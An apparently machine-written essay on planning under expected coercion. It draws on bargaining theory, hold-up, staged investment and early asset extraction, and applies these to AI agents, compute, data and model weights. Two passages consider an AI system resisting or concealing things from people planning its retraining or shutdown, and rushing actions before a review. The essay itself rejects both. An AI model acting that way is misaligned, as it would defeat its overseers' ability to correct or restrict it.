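# How AI agents should plan when they expect to be coerced later

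## Expected coercion and why it changes plans before any threat is made

Coercion means getting another party to act by threatening to make it worse off if it refuses. States coerce one another over territory and weapons, plaintiffs coerce defendants into settling lawsuits, and kidnappers coerce families into paying. Most research on coercion starts when someone issues a threat, but a party that sees the threat coming has options it will lose once the demand arrives. It can arm itself, hide what it owns, look for allies, depend less on the other side, give something up early, or commit in advance to a response.

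AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps with limited supervision. An agent may plan on behalf of a firm or government that expects threats, or it may itself expect people to restrict what it does. A government may also expect threats because of a rival's AI. The theory for all three cases comes mostly from the study of war, where political scientists and economists have worked out the logic of threats in some detail.

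### Threats, assurances and outside options

The economist Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. A party using brute force takes what it wants without the victim's help, while a coercer needs the victim to do something, even if only to leave. In Schelling's example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but a guard who wants to take him to jail uses a painful hold to make him walk there. Violence therefore coerces only if the victim anticipates it and can avoid it by giving in.

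The challenger is the party that may make a threat, and the target is the party that expects it. Deterrence uses threats to prevent an action, while compellence, Schelling's term in *The Art of Commitment*, uses them to force one. They differ in who has to move and when. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it and can then wait. To make the parked driver leave, a second driver has to approach so fast that only the parked driver can still prevent a crash. Compellence also needs a deadline and some statement of how much is enough, which a demand to stay put doesn't. The demands a target fears are usually compellent, such as handing over an island or signing a new contract, but many of its preparations are deterrent.

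A threat is credible if the target believes that the challenger would carry it out after a refusal. For coercion to work, the target also needs an assurance, which is the challenger's promise not to punish a target that complies or make further demands. If punishment will follow either way, the target has no reason to give in. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a stronger challenger makes more believable threats but less believable assurances, because it would gain more from a second demand. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, puts the success rate of strong states at only about a third and attributes many of the failures to targets that expected punishment even if they complied.

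A party's outside option is what it gets if it refuses and the relationship ends. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares international disputes with civil lawsuits. The outside option is war in a dispute and a trial in a lawsuit, and both are expensive. A litigant with a strong case gets a better settlement without going to trial, because the other side knows what a trial would bring. Most of the reasoning about early preparation rests on this effect, that a party can gain from improving an outside option it never uses.

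### Adjusting, attacking and insuring

A preemptive adjustment is a change of plan that a party makes because it expects a threat, before anyone has made one. It need not involve force, unlike preemptive and preventive attacks, with which it is easily confused. Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines preemption as a response to an attack that seems imminent, made to gain the advantage of striking first. A preventive attack responds to a slower danger, a rival who is growing stronger, on the reasoning that it is better to fight now than later. Levy notes that states can also respond to a rising rival by arming, finding allies or reviving their economies. These responses are adjustments because they change the state's own position and leave the rival's forces and property alone.

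Mobilization is hard to classify because it falls near the border between adjustment and preemptive attack. A state that calls up its troops has hurt nobody, so by the definition it has only adjusted. But in July 1914 the German chancellor worried that Britain and France might mistake German moves for a bluff, when he said that "for us mobilization means war". Where military plans tie the call-up to an offensive, a rival has little reason to wait to see whether an attack will follow.

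It seems right to count sabotage as a small preventive attack, although Levy lists covert action among the alternatives to preventive war, alongside alliances and economic renewal. An agent who secretly wrecks a rival's factory destroys part of the rival's strength by force, as a preventive strike does openly.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report written for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range strategy office, objects that any distinction between preemption and prevention is based more on moral preference than on analysis. The objection has some merit, since governments like to describe their own attacks as answers to imminent ones. But the distinction is still useful, because someone facing a stronger rival in ten years has time to try the alternatives on Levy's list, while someone facing an attack tomorrow has few choices.

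Ordinary insurance differs from all of these because the danger does not respond to it. Buying a policy does not make a flood rise higher, whereas a challenger sizes its demand to what the target can withstand. Legal-costs cover is a borderline case. A firm may buy it simply to spread a risk, as it would buy fire insurance. But Sechser observes that a litigant whose costs a wealthy third party pays has less to fear from a trial and can negotiate a better settlement. Once the opponent knows about the cover, it changes the settlement, so the firm has made a preemptive adjustment whether or not it meant to.

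### Why a deal usually exists, and why the parties may miss it

The standard model of bargaining under threat comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995). Fearon starts from the fact that fighting destroys value, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever division a war would produce. An explanation of war between rational parties must therefore include what prevented such an agreement, and Fearon finds that most of the familiar explanations do not.

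In the model, parties A and B dispute something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. Fighting costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, whoever wins, so it is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. A prefers any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to a fight, and B prefers any division that gives A less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> to a fight. The settlement range lies between those two points, and its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, the total cost the parties avoid by not fighting.

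In Fearon's numerical example, two people are dividing $100, and either can start a fight over it. Each has a 50% chance of winning the full $100, and fighting costs each of them $20, so the fight is worth $30 to each on average (0.5 × 100 − 20). Both do better with any split that gives each of them at least $31.

The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if the parties estimate it differently. It also assumes that neither side likes gambling over the stakes and that the parties can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but doubts that many prizes are indivisible, since parties can usually add money to a deal or link one issue to another. For example, two princes could have taken turns on the Spanish throne in 1870, but domestic politics and custom ruled that out.

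Fearon concludes that two obstacles can prevent a settlement. The first is that each side has private information and a motive to misrepresent it. In the $100 case, if each side is sure it would win, each values the fight at $80 and no split can satisfy both. Talking should correct such errors, but each side gains from seeming tougher than it is, so the other has little reason to believe what it says. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had already dismissed such warnings as "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

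A party also cannot always prove its strength without weakening itself. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds, provided it attacked at once. Japan could have narrowed the disagreement only by revealing how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely. Fearon qualifies this explanation because he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of victory because an opponent stood firm, and he suspects that limits on reasoning explain many disagreements about relative strength.

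The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one side would gain by breaking it later. This can happen even when the parties know everything about each other. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot.

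In the $100 case, suppose that whoever attacks first wins three times out of four. Attacking is then worth 75 − 20 = $55 to either side. A peaceful split would have to give each side at least $55, but there is only $100 to share, so no settlement range remains. Fearon doubts that many wars have had this pure form. European leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but even they did not reason that one side would always have to attack. More plausibly, large first-strike advantages narrow the settlement range and leave less room for error. A similar problem can make a declining state attack a growing one, because the growing state cannot commit to keeping its future demands modest.

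### The base case

A numerical example can help compare the ways of preparing. The target holds assets worth 100. With probability 0.5, the other party is coercive and will demand some of those assets. Otherwise, it leaves the target alone. If the target refuses and the two sides fight, the target wins with probability 0.4. The winner takes everything, and each side loses 20 in the fighting.

Fighting is therefore worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 to the target and 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 to the challenger. Both sides prefer any settlement in which the challenger takes more than 40 and less than 80 to fighting. Who controls the bargaining determines where in that range they settle. In Sechser's model the challenger makes one final demand, and its best demand is its chance of winning plus the target's cost of fighting, here 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, or 80 of the 100. The target keeps 20, the same as it expects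 from fighting, and by convention an indifferent party chooses peace.

| Outcome | Target gets | Challenger gets |
|---|---|---|
| The other party is not coercive | 100 | 0 |
| The target accepts the final demand of 80 | 20 | 80 |
| The target refuses and they fight | 20 | 40 |

A target that makes no preparations can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. An adjustment is worth making if the target can then expect more than 60 after subtracting what it gives up to make the adjustment.

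Once the demand arrives, the target gets 20 whether it complies or fights, so it can only do better by acting earlier. Suppose it could raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.5 beforehand. A fight would then be worth 30 to it, the challenger could take only 70, and the value of waiting would rise from 60 to 65. The improvement is worth up to 5 to the target, even though no fight happens with or without it. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* makes the general point that a state secures a better deal by strengthening its bottom line.

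The base case lets the challenger make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is the worst arrangement for the target. If the two sides split the gains from avoiding a fight evenly, the target would keep 40 and the value of waiting would be 70. Better odds would still be worth 5 to the target, since raising its chance of winning to 0.5 would increase its share to 50 and the value of waiting to 75. The base case also leaves out people's tendency to refuse final offers they find unfair, even when refusing costs them money. Sechser cites experiments that show this, and a target asked to give up four fifths of its property might well react the same way.

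The base case also assumes that both sides know the odds and the costs. Suppose the challenger cannot tell whether a fight would cost the target 20 or only 10. A target with the higher cost accepts a demand of 80, while one with the lower cost refuses anything above 70. The challenger can ask for 70 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 80 and risk a fight that is worth only 40 to it. Under Sechser's formula, the gamble is worthwhile whenever the chance that the target has the lower cost is below one in four, so some fights occur even though neither side has miscalculated.

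Finally, the base case has only one demand. If a second dispute may follow, a target that gives in shows the challenger how much it will tolerate. If the second dispute has half the present value of the first and the same uncertainty about costs, the weaker target will refuse any first demand above 75, though it would have accepted 80 in the base case, because refusing lets it pass for the tougher type in the second dispute.

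### Whose plan it is

These calculations do not depend on who the planner is. Whether the planner ought to act on them does.

The first case is an AI acting for a principal, which may be a person, firm or state. It might manage a company's purchasing and expect a supplier to raise prices once the company cannot easily leave. Both the 100 at stake and any losses belong to the company. Fearon deliberately sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, but delegation to an AI can also separate the one who decides from those who bear the losses. An agent that ignored the 20 lost in fighting would value a fight at 40, when it is really worth 20 to the principal. It would then refuse a demand of 70 and start a fight, even though accepting would leave the principal with 30.

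When a state or developer faces a rival's AI, the planner is a human institution, and the AI makes the rival strong enough to threaten it. No authority can enforce agreements between states, so commitment problems apply in full. The odds are also hard to know, because much of what an AI system can do is visible only to those who run it. A company threatened by a domestic competitor is better placed because it can go to court.

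The remaining case is an AI system that expects people to restrict it, for instance by retraining it, limiting its access or shutting it down. It would be a mistake to treat these people as the challenger and the system as the target, which would make the calculation favor concealment and resistance against those responsible for the system. The base case assumes that the target owns its assets and the challenger has no right to them. But an AI system's access and freedom to act come from the people who run it, who answer for what it does and may have good reason to take them back. Legitimate oversight may well involve threats, so a threat alone doesn't show that the party making it is a challenger in this sense. Schelling points out that the law deals with criminals by threatening to hurt them, and that even libraries and tax agencies run campaigns to coerce people into returning books or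 paying what they owe. Bargaining theory can't establish how far the authority of the people who run an AI system extends, or what the system may do when it believes they are wrong. Those questions need a separate argument.

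## What owners do when they expect their assets to be seized

The base case treated the target's assets as fixed, but most targets decide how much to build and how fast to use what they have. A target that expects to lose an asset may build less of it, build it in stages, or extract its value before losing it.

In December 2006 the Russian government was close to forcing Shell to hand over its controlling stake in Sakhalin-II, a huge liquefied gas project. The official reason was environmental, but according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, most observers saw a typical case of a government claiming a larger share once a company had spent its money. Outright seizure is brute force in Schelling's sense, but a government can also threaten seizure to coerce the owner into paying higher taxes or signing a new contract. The owner prepares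 for both in much the same way, because in either case it expects to lose the returns on money it cannot get back.

### Hold-up

Hold-up means taking the returns on an investment after the investor can no longer withdraw it. The investor could have walked away before building and lost nothing, but walking away afterwards means losing the whole investment, so the other side can demand much more.

Suppose an investment of *K* yields 20√*K*, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the challenger seizes the whole yield with probability *q*. The investor's expected profit is (1 − *q*) × 20√*K* − *K*. The last unit invested adds (1 − *q*) × 10/√*K* to the expected yield and costs 1. The investor stops investing when these are equal, at *K* = (10(1 − *q*))².

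| Chance of seizure | Investment | Investor's expected profit | Challenger's expected take | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 81 | 18 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 18 | 19 |

Total surplus is the yield minus the investment, whoever ends up with the yield. When the risk of seizure rises from 0 to 0.5, the investor loses 75 and the challenger gains 50. Total surplus falls by 25 because the investor builds less, and this loss occurs even if no seizure follows.

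The challenger does best at a risk of 0.5 and would gain from a binding promise never to exceed it. But once the asset exists, the challenger's best option is to take everything, and an investor who is sure this will happen builds nothing. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, except that it results in lost investment rather than war.

Small risks reduce surplus only slightly in this example. A risk of 0.1 cuts investment by 19 but surplus by only 1, because the units the investor gives up first were barely worth building.

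Chinese farmland offers a test of both points. In *Hazards of Expropriation*, Jacoby, Li and Rozelle (2002) used a 1995 survey of 727 households in 31 northeastern villages, where local leaders periodically took plots from some households and gave them to others. They estimated each plot's risk of reallocation from how long households had held 2,898 plots. The risk for the median plot was about 11% a year. For 68% of the plots they asked about, the farmer had no idea when the contract would end.

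They then compared two kinds of fertilizer. Organic fertilizer, a mixture of manure, dredged soil and farmyard waste, takes days to spread and improves the soil for four or five years. Chemical fertilizer lasts one season. On 961 plots with detailed records, farmers facing a higher risk of losing their land used less organic fertilizer, but their use of chemical fertilizer did not differ significantly. If farmers in the riskier villages had simply been poorer or less careful, they would probably have used less of both. Households that also had private plots, which leaders rarely took, put more organic fertilizer on those, and the difference was close to what the risk estimates predicted. The main weakness is that nearly all the variation in risk is between villages, which leaves only 31 independent cases to compare. Some unmeasured difference between villages could have affected the use of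 organic fertilizer alone.

The farmers clearly reacted, but their reaction cost them little. Jacoby and colleagues calculated that guaranteeing tenure for 15 or 30 years would have raised the value of the median plot by at most 1%. Organic fertilizer adds little to the maize harvest, and the village was mostly responsible for the expensive improvements, such as canals and terraces. The same fear should cost far more when an owner, such as an oil company, has to pay for expensive, long-lasting investments alone.

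### Building slowly

An oil company also deals with the same government for decades, which gives it a way to limit hold-up. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, start from the fact that no court can make a sovereign government keep a contract with a foreign company. If the two dealt with each other only once, the company would expect the government to seize the output and would not invest. A contract can work only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each side always gains more by keeping it than by breaking it.

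In the model, the company decides each period how much to invest. The government then sees the output and either takes its agreed share or seizes everything. If it seizes everything, the company never invests again. The simplest contract would fix the investment and the government's share permanently, with the investment small enough that the government would not gain by seizing everything.

The company can do better by paying the government later. A government that cares only about the present value of its income does not mind waiting if the later payments are large enough to make up for the delay. Investment starts too low, then rises as those payments come closer, because the government has more to lose by seizing the assets and the company can safely invest more.

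In the paper's numerical example, good and bad periods are equally likely. An investment of *I* produces 4√*I* in a good period and nothing in a bad one, so the efficient investment is 1. If both sides value next period's income at 7/8 of this period's, the company starts by investing about 0.26. Its investment rises after each good period, to 0.43, then 0.71, then 1, and stays the same after a bad one. The first good period produces about 2.04. The government receives none of it, but the payments it can expect later have a present value of 2.04, just enough to stop it from seizing the output. If both sides are less patient and value next period's income at only 5/8 of this period's, investment levels off at about 0.83.

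The company's share of the future returns shrinks as the government's grows. The economist Raymond Vernon described this shift in 1971 as the obsolescing bargain, in which a host government gains bargaining power once the company has invested. In Vernon's account, the government uses this power to force better terms. In the model, the company agrees to the shift at the start because the promise of later payments to the government protects its early investment. Rising taxes on a foreign company may therefore be either a breach of the original agreement or part of it.

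Researchers first applied Vernon's idea to mining and oil, and some doubt that it fits manufacturing. In the Mexican car industry, local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them, which may have shifted power towards the manufacturers. Thomas and Worrall reply that such effects would have to be especially strong to outweigh the general tendency.

Companies seem to build in stages for this reason. Thomas and Worrall cite evidence that chemical firms departed from the best engineering plan so they would have something new to offer when a government pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a Canadian tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. When it resumed the project, it split the investment into six stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

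One objection is that the company's threat never to return is hard to believe, since both sides would gain by starting again after a seizure. Thomas and Worrall also solve a version in which the two sides start again, on the terms most favorable to the company. Investment still rises over time, but the parties need more patience to reach the efficient level. In a simple case without good and bad periods, the minimum discount factor needed to reach that level increases from 0.5 to about 0.71.

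The threat also stops working once the company has carried it out. The United States carried out a similar threat in 1963, when it cut off aid to Sri Lanka for nationalizing some of the American oil companies' facilities. With no aid left to lose, Sri Lanka nationalized nearly all the rest.

The best evidence on slow building comes from oil. *I'll pay you later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) covers 2,620 fields in 49 countries that the seven largest Western oil companies owned or operated and that began producing between 1974 and 1999. It groups the countries by how tightly domestic institutions constrain the government. Investment, production and tax payments came about two years later in countries with weak constraints than in those with strong ones. At an interest rate of 10%, this delay makes a field worth about 8% less. The estimated loss in tax revenue is roughly $120 million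 a year for a typical country with weak institutions.

Bad roads or slow officials could also delay an oil field, so Paltseva and colleagues added fields going back to 1960. In the early 1960s the two groups of countries developed their fields at the same pace. The gap opened after 1968, as Britain, France and the United States became less willing to defend their companies' contracts by force, and soon reached about six years. Roads and officials are unlikely to have worsened that much in the same few years. The delay also shrank over time, as the model predicts, and disappeared about 20 years after a company entered a country.

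Thomas and Worrall's explanation for the companies' delay is less certain. A company that cannot reverse an investment may wait simply to learn how a government will behave, which would also slow output and taxes.

Seizures were rare. Between 1960 and 1976, governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership, but those firms held only 4.4% of the foreign-owned assets in those countries. FREE Policy Briefs attribute the low figure partly to contracts that had already delayed investment and payments to make seizure less attractive, so the figure doesn't show that the risk was harmless.

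### When leaving is too easy

In Thomas and Worrall's model, a company that leaves earns nothing, but in Schnitzer's *Expropriation and Control Rights* (1996), it can produce abroad. The company makes one large investment at the start. Each year it chooses whether to produce in the host country or shift production abroad, and the government then decides how much to take.

Suppose a plant earns 10 a year while the company stays and nothing once it leaves, and the government values next year's income at 80% of this year's. Seizing the plant brings the government 10 once. A tax of 2 a year from now on is also worth 10, so the government gains nothing by seizing the plant if the tax is at least 2. If the company could earn 5 a year elsewhere, it would pay up to 5 a year to stay. Any tax between 2 and 5 can therefore last, provided it leaves the company enough to recover what it invested.

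If the company could earn 9 elsewhere, it would pay at most 1 a year to stay. The government knows this and does better by seizing the 10 at once. The company's ability to leave prevents a deal, because the company can't promise the government enough to make restraint worthwhile. One remedy is to build a larger plant. If the plant earned 12 a year, the government would need a tax of at least 2.4 to leave it alone, and the company would pay up to 3. The company may therefore build more than would otherwise be efficient, to show that it will stay.

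A company in a weak position has the opposite problem. If the government could run the plant without the company and still earn 9 a year, it would need to receive 9.2 a year to refrain from seizing the plant. The company would keep 0.8 a year, so it would invest little or nothing.

In the base case, where the challenger made one demand on assets that already existed, a better outside option always helped the target. But a target that needs the challenger's restraint for years must also be worth more to the challenger as a continuing partner than as a victim. This limits how far the target should reduce its dependence on the challenger.

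### Taking value out early

An owner who already has an asset that can run out, such as oil or timber, can respond to the risk of seizure by using it faster. Suppose oil sells for 100 now and will sell for 105 next year, and the interest rate is 4%. A secure owner waits, because 100 in the bank would grow only to 104. If there is a 10% chance of losing the field before then, waiting yields 94.5 on average, which is less than 104, so the owner should pump the oil now.

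Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, derive the same result for trees. A constant yearly risk of losing the timber affects the owner's decision exactly as a higher interest rate would. If a stand gains 5% a year in value and money earns 4%, the owner lets it grow (leaving aside the value of replanting). A 2% yearly risk raises the required return to 6%, so the owner cuts. Because the risk makes future returns count for less, it gives owners reason both to spend less on creating them and to collect existing ones sooner.

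*Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of “News”* (Çakır Melek, 2014) compiles fifty years of data on Venezuela's oil industry, which the state took over in 1975. From 1957 the companies explored less and cut their workforce, while production continued to grow. Reserves stopped growing and then shrank. Output per worker rose until 1970, largely because the companies employed fewer people to search for new oil, though the rise looked like growing efficiency.

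Output per worker, relative to the US industry, was about a third lower in the five years after nationalization than in the five years before. The state had lost most of the foreign staff who held the key technical and managerial positions. Çakır Melek built a model of the industry that reproduces about 80% of the path of productivity from 1961 to 1980. In the model, nationalization cut the industry's profits over those years by 65%, and a sudden takeover would have been more disruptive at first but less costly in the long run. The model simulates one country, so the exact figures deserve caution, but it illustrates what a challenger can lose by giving years of warning.

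Oil companies held back new fields in risky countries but hurried production in Venezuela. These reactions are consistent if the companies had different expectations in the two cases. A company entering a country can offer to invest more if the government leaves its assets alone. Once the company is convinced that a takeover is coming whatever it does, that offer can't protect it, and it may as well empty the fields it has.

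Political violence can also make owners fear losing their assets. Merrill and Orlando (2020), in *Oil at risk*, combined monthly oil output in the Middle East and North Africa with records of political attacks from 1996 to 2014. They chose national oil monopolies because these can't move their business abroad. Output rose after attacks, and the effect lasted from 6 to 15 months after the violence. Attacks on the police and the government, the institutions that protect property, accounted for most of the effect. Merrill and Orlando conclude that the companies pumped oil sooner because they feared losing it. Their checks make it unlikely that military needs explain the increase, but a government under attack might also want money quickly to buy political support, and we can't tell from output figures which motive the managers had.

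The evidence from American forests bears more directly on individual owners. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids owners to damage the habitat of a protected species that lives on their land, but it does not restrict similar land where the species is absent. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in pines that are usually more than 70 years old, so an owner who cuts the trees before the birds arrive can keep the timber without breaking the law.

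Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, show that a landowner gains by cutting timber early if the chance of restriction multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of cutting too soon. Protecting a single colony of red-cockaded woodpeckers could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in timber. At the upper figure, a 10% chance of restriction would justify losing up to $20,000 by cutting early.

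Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990, using the number of woodpecker colonies nearby as a measure of the risk. A 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of being harvested in that period. With 171 colonies, roughly the average in the area where the birds were most common, the chance was 50.9%. Owners with that many colonies nearby also cut their trees about three years younger than owners with few. Lueck and Michael suspect that a small number of owners made large changes, since the average would fall by three years if one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70. One owner, Ben Cone, shortened his harvest cycle from 80 years to 40.

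The effect is modest, and it was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within 5 miles, where the risk should be greatest. The law may already have prevented harvests on some of those plots, which would hide part of the effect. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also finds that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut. Though the effect was modest, Lueck and Michael estimate that the early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

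By contrast, Lueck and Michael found little sign of early cutting in a survey of 530 forest owners covering 1993 to 1997. The survey recorded less about the timber, so it may have missed an effect. The result may also reflect a change in government policy. In 1992 the government drafted rules that halved the area of old pine an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 it started a program called Safe Harbor, under which owners who protect the birds they already have face no further restrictions if more arrive. If this assurance explains the drop in early cutting, the government reduced the damage by making its future demands predictable. The survey can't separate the two explanations. However, owners who sold pine straw, which they can gather without disturbing the woodpeckers, did not cut early, which supports the view that owners were responding to costs.

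### Computing power, data and model weights

An agent that expects seizure would neglect investments that pay off only if it keeps the assets for years, such as maintaining soil, exploration or training staff. It would quickly sell or consume what it would otherwise lose. It would build slowly where the challenger wants more investment and has a reason to wait for it before seizing the assets. None of the field studies concerns AI, so how far they apply to AI assets depends on whether the owner can use the asset up, whether a seizer could run it, and whether taking it deprives the owner of it.

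Computing power is the closest match. A data center is expensive and hard to move, so it is exposed to hold-up much as a factory is. A company that distrusts a host government has reason to build one in stages. But the company can't use up a data center early, as it could an oil field, because next year's computing hours aren't available this year. It can only run the chips at full load and spend less on maintenance and upgrades.

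The owner's safety depends heavily on what the seizer could do with the building. In a version of their model with lasting equipment, Thomas and Worrall consider a government that cannot operate what it seizes and gains only the current output and the scrap value. Venezuela could operate its oil fields, but less productively without the foreign staff. A data center full of standard chips is probably easier to run or resell, so its owner's threat to leave would be less of a deterrent. The owner is safer if the equipment needs software, spare parts or expertise that only it or its suppliers can provide.

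The analogy is weaker for data, because a thief who copies a dataset leaves the original behind. The owner loses the advantage of being the only one to have it. Using data doesn't exhaust it either, but that advantage can run out, so an owner who expects a leak has reason to use or sell the data soon. Data that goes out of date is better protected, because whoever takes a copy still needs updates, which the owner can stop supplying.

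Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. They are easy to copy, and a thief with enough computing power can run them without the developer's help. Training costs a great deal before the model earns anything, so the hold-up problem is severe. A developer that fears theft might spend less on training or release the model sooner. A finished model is hard to hand over in stages, but the developer can offer a series of models, and a government that seizes the current one may lose access to the next. If a government bans the use of a model instead of taking it, having a copy doesn't help the developer, whose position is then closer to that of the forest owners.

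An AI agent that makes such decisions for a firm needs a good estimate of the risk. In the worked case, an agent that puts the chance of seizure at 0.5 when it is really 0.1 invests 25 instead of 81, and the firm's expected profit falls from 81 to 65. The opposite mistake also lowers expected profit by 16, from 25 to 9. With assets that run out, an agent that waits too long can still cut the trees if no one has taken them, but one that cuts too early can't put them back. The firm's owners should therefore make any decision to use up something the firm can't replace.

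An AI system that rushed to take actions before a review that might forbid them would be doing what the forest owners did, and would defeat the purpose of the review. But the forest owners acted legally on their own land, while the system's access belongs to the people who run it. People planning a restriction can reduce the opportunity to rush by limiting what the system can do between the announcement and the date the restriction takes effect.

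## Reducing dependence on the party that may threaten

A target can also prepare by depending less on the challenger. Many threats are threats to withhold something the target buys, such as payment services, rare earths or computer chips, and a buyer with a good second supplier can refuse the demand. But second suppliers usually cost more, and a shared system such as a payment network becomes less useful to everyone when some of its users leave.

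### Policy first, demands second

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models one dominant country and many others that buy from it. It defines anti-coercion policy as measures a government takes in advance to change what the dominant country will later demand. The main example is finance, where banks in each country use a mix of the dominant country's global services and a home alternative. Both work better the more banks use them, but the global services benefit from users anywhere, while each home alternative benefits only from users in its own country.

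Each government first taxes or subsidizes its banks' use of the two services, and it can't change these policies later. The dominant country then makes each foreign bank a final offer. The bank must pay a sum and change what it buys, or lose access to the global service. Each bank accepts or refuses, and business goes ahead on those terms.

If a bank earns *V* with access and *V*<sub>0</sub> without it, it will pay at most *V* − *V*<sub>0</sub> to keep access. That difference is the dominant country's power over the bank, and in the basic model the country demands all of it. The bank is left with *V*<sub>0</sub> however valuable the access was, so its government can help only by raising *V*<sub>0</sub>.

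The dominant country gains from widening the gap between its service and the alternatives, whether by improving its own or weakening the others. It therefore presses foreign banks to use their home service less, since a service with few users is a poor fallback. Low prices can also weaken alternatives. Clayton and colleagues argue that China may gain by subsidizing its manufactured exports, because cheap imports keep other countries' industries small and leave those countries dependent on China.

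Governments have a reason to step in because each bank ignores its own small effect on the quality of the home service. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, show how a dominant country can exploit this. Suppose the United States threatens each firm in a small European country with export controls unless it stops using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Every firm that complies makes the equipment less useful to the others, which makes them easier to coerce. A government would take that effect into account, but threatening the government has a different advantage, because the dominant country can use its hold over one industry to change what another one does.

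In the basic model, a country ends up with *V*<sub>0</sub> whether or not it uses the global service. Using the service therefore brings no benefit, and every payment sent through it could have strengthened the home system instead. The best policy is the extreme one of banning the global service and subsidizing the home one. When every government does this, world finance splits into separate national systems and the dominant country loses all its power. Every country is then worse off than if nobody had been able to make threats.

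This result depends on coercion being certain and on the dominant country taking everything it can. In their more general model, Clayton and colleagues find only a tendency in the same direction. If prices and the quality of the alternative don't depend on how many firms use it, the best policy is to do nothing.

### When every country protects itself

The problem remains when coercion is possible but not certain. Suppose the chance of coercion is 0.5. Access to the global service is worth 100 to a country and the home alternative is worth 40, so the dominant country can demand up to 60. If the dependent country spends 10 in advance to raise the value of the alternative to 70, the dominant country can demand only up to 30.

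A country that waits can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. One that invests can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 70 − 10 = 75, so it should invest. But every other country can make the same calculation. As they all move business to their home systems, the global service loses users, and its value falls to, say, 80.

| The country's choice | If the others wait | If the others invest |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 60 |
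| Invest | 75 | 65 |

Each country gains 5 by investing, whatever the others do. If every country invests for that reason, each gets 65 instead of the 70 it would have had if all had waited. The dominant country also loses, because the average amount it can collect from each country falls from 30 to 5.

Protection is harmful in this way only when the risk of coercion is in a middle range. With these numbers, a single country gains by investing if the risk is above 1/3, and the countries gain from all investing if it is above 0.6. Between those two levels, each country has good reason to protect itself, but all would do better if none did. The harm also depends on how much value the shared service loses. At a risk of 0.5, the countries would gain from all investing if access to the service were still worth more than 90.

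### Near-total control of an input

Countries may be able to stay on the right side of that line, because a supplier's power does not rise in proportion to its market share. Clayton and colleagues measure power as the share of profits that a country's producers would lose without the dominant country's inputs, after they have had time to adjust their purchases. The loss depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. If the dominant country withholds a share *ω* of the foreign supply of an input, the effective price of that supply is multiplied by (1/(1 − *ω*))<sup>1/(*σ* − 1)</sup>. They set *σ* at 1.78 for finance, where switching is hard, and at 6 for other goods and services.

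| Share of foreign supply withheld | Price multiple, finance | Price multiple, other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.15 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.82 |

The overall loss is far smaller than one might expect from the finance column, because the average country spends about 5% of its input budget on finance and buys only 17% of that abroad. But the difference between 80% and 90% control is still very large.

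Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues find that finance is an important source of US power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. The United States supplies on average 22% of the financial services that other countries buy abroad, and China supplies about 5%. Together with allies such as Japan, Britain and the euro area, the United States supplies 78%, so its financial power depends heavily on whether its allies join in.

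A country that fears financial sanctions may be able to withstand much of the pressure if it has a second provider with a tenth of the market. The second provider gains little power of its own, because losing a tenth of supply does little harm. Russia seems to have prepared in this way after the sanctions of 2014. By one set of estimates, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93% to 84%, and Russia also imported fewer of these services overall. Clayton and colleagues calculate that these changes roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, and suggest that this may partly explain why the sanctions of 2022 had a muted effect. However, the data are poor, and another source shows little change in the coalition's share.

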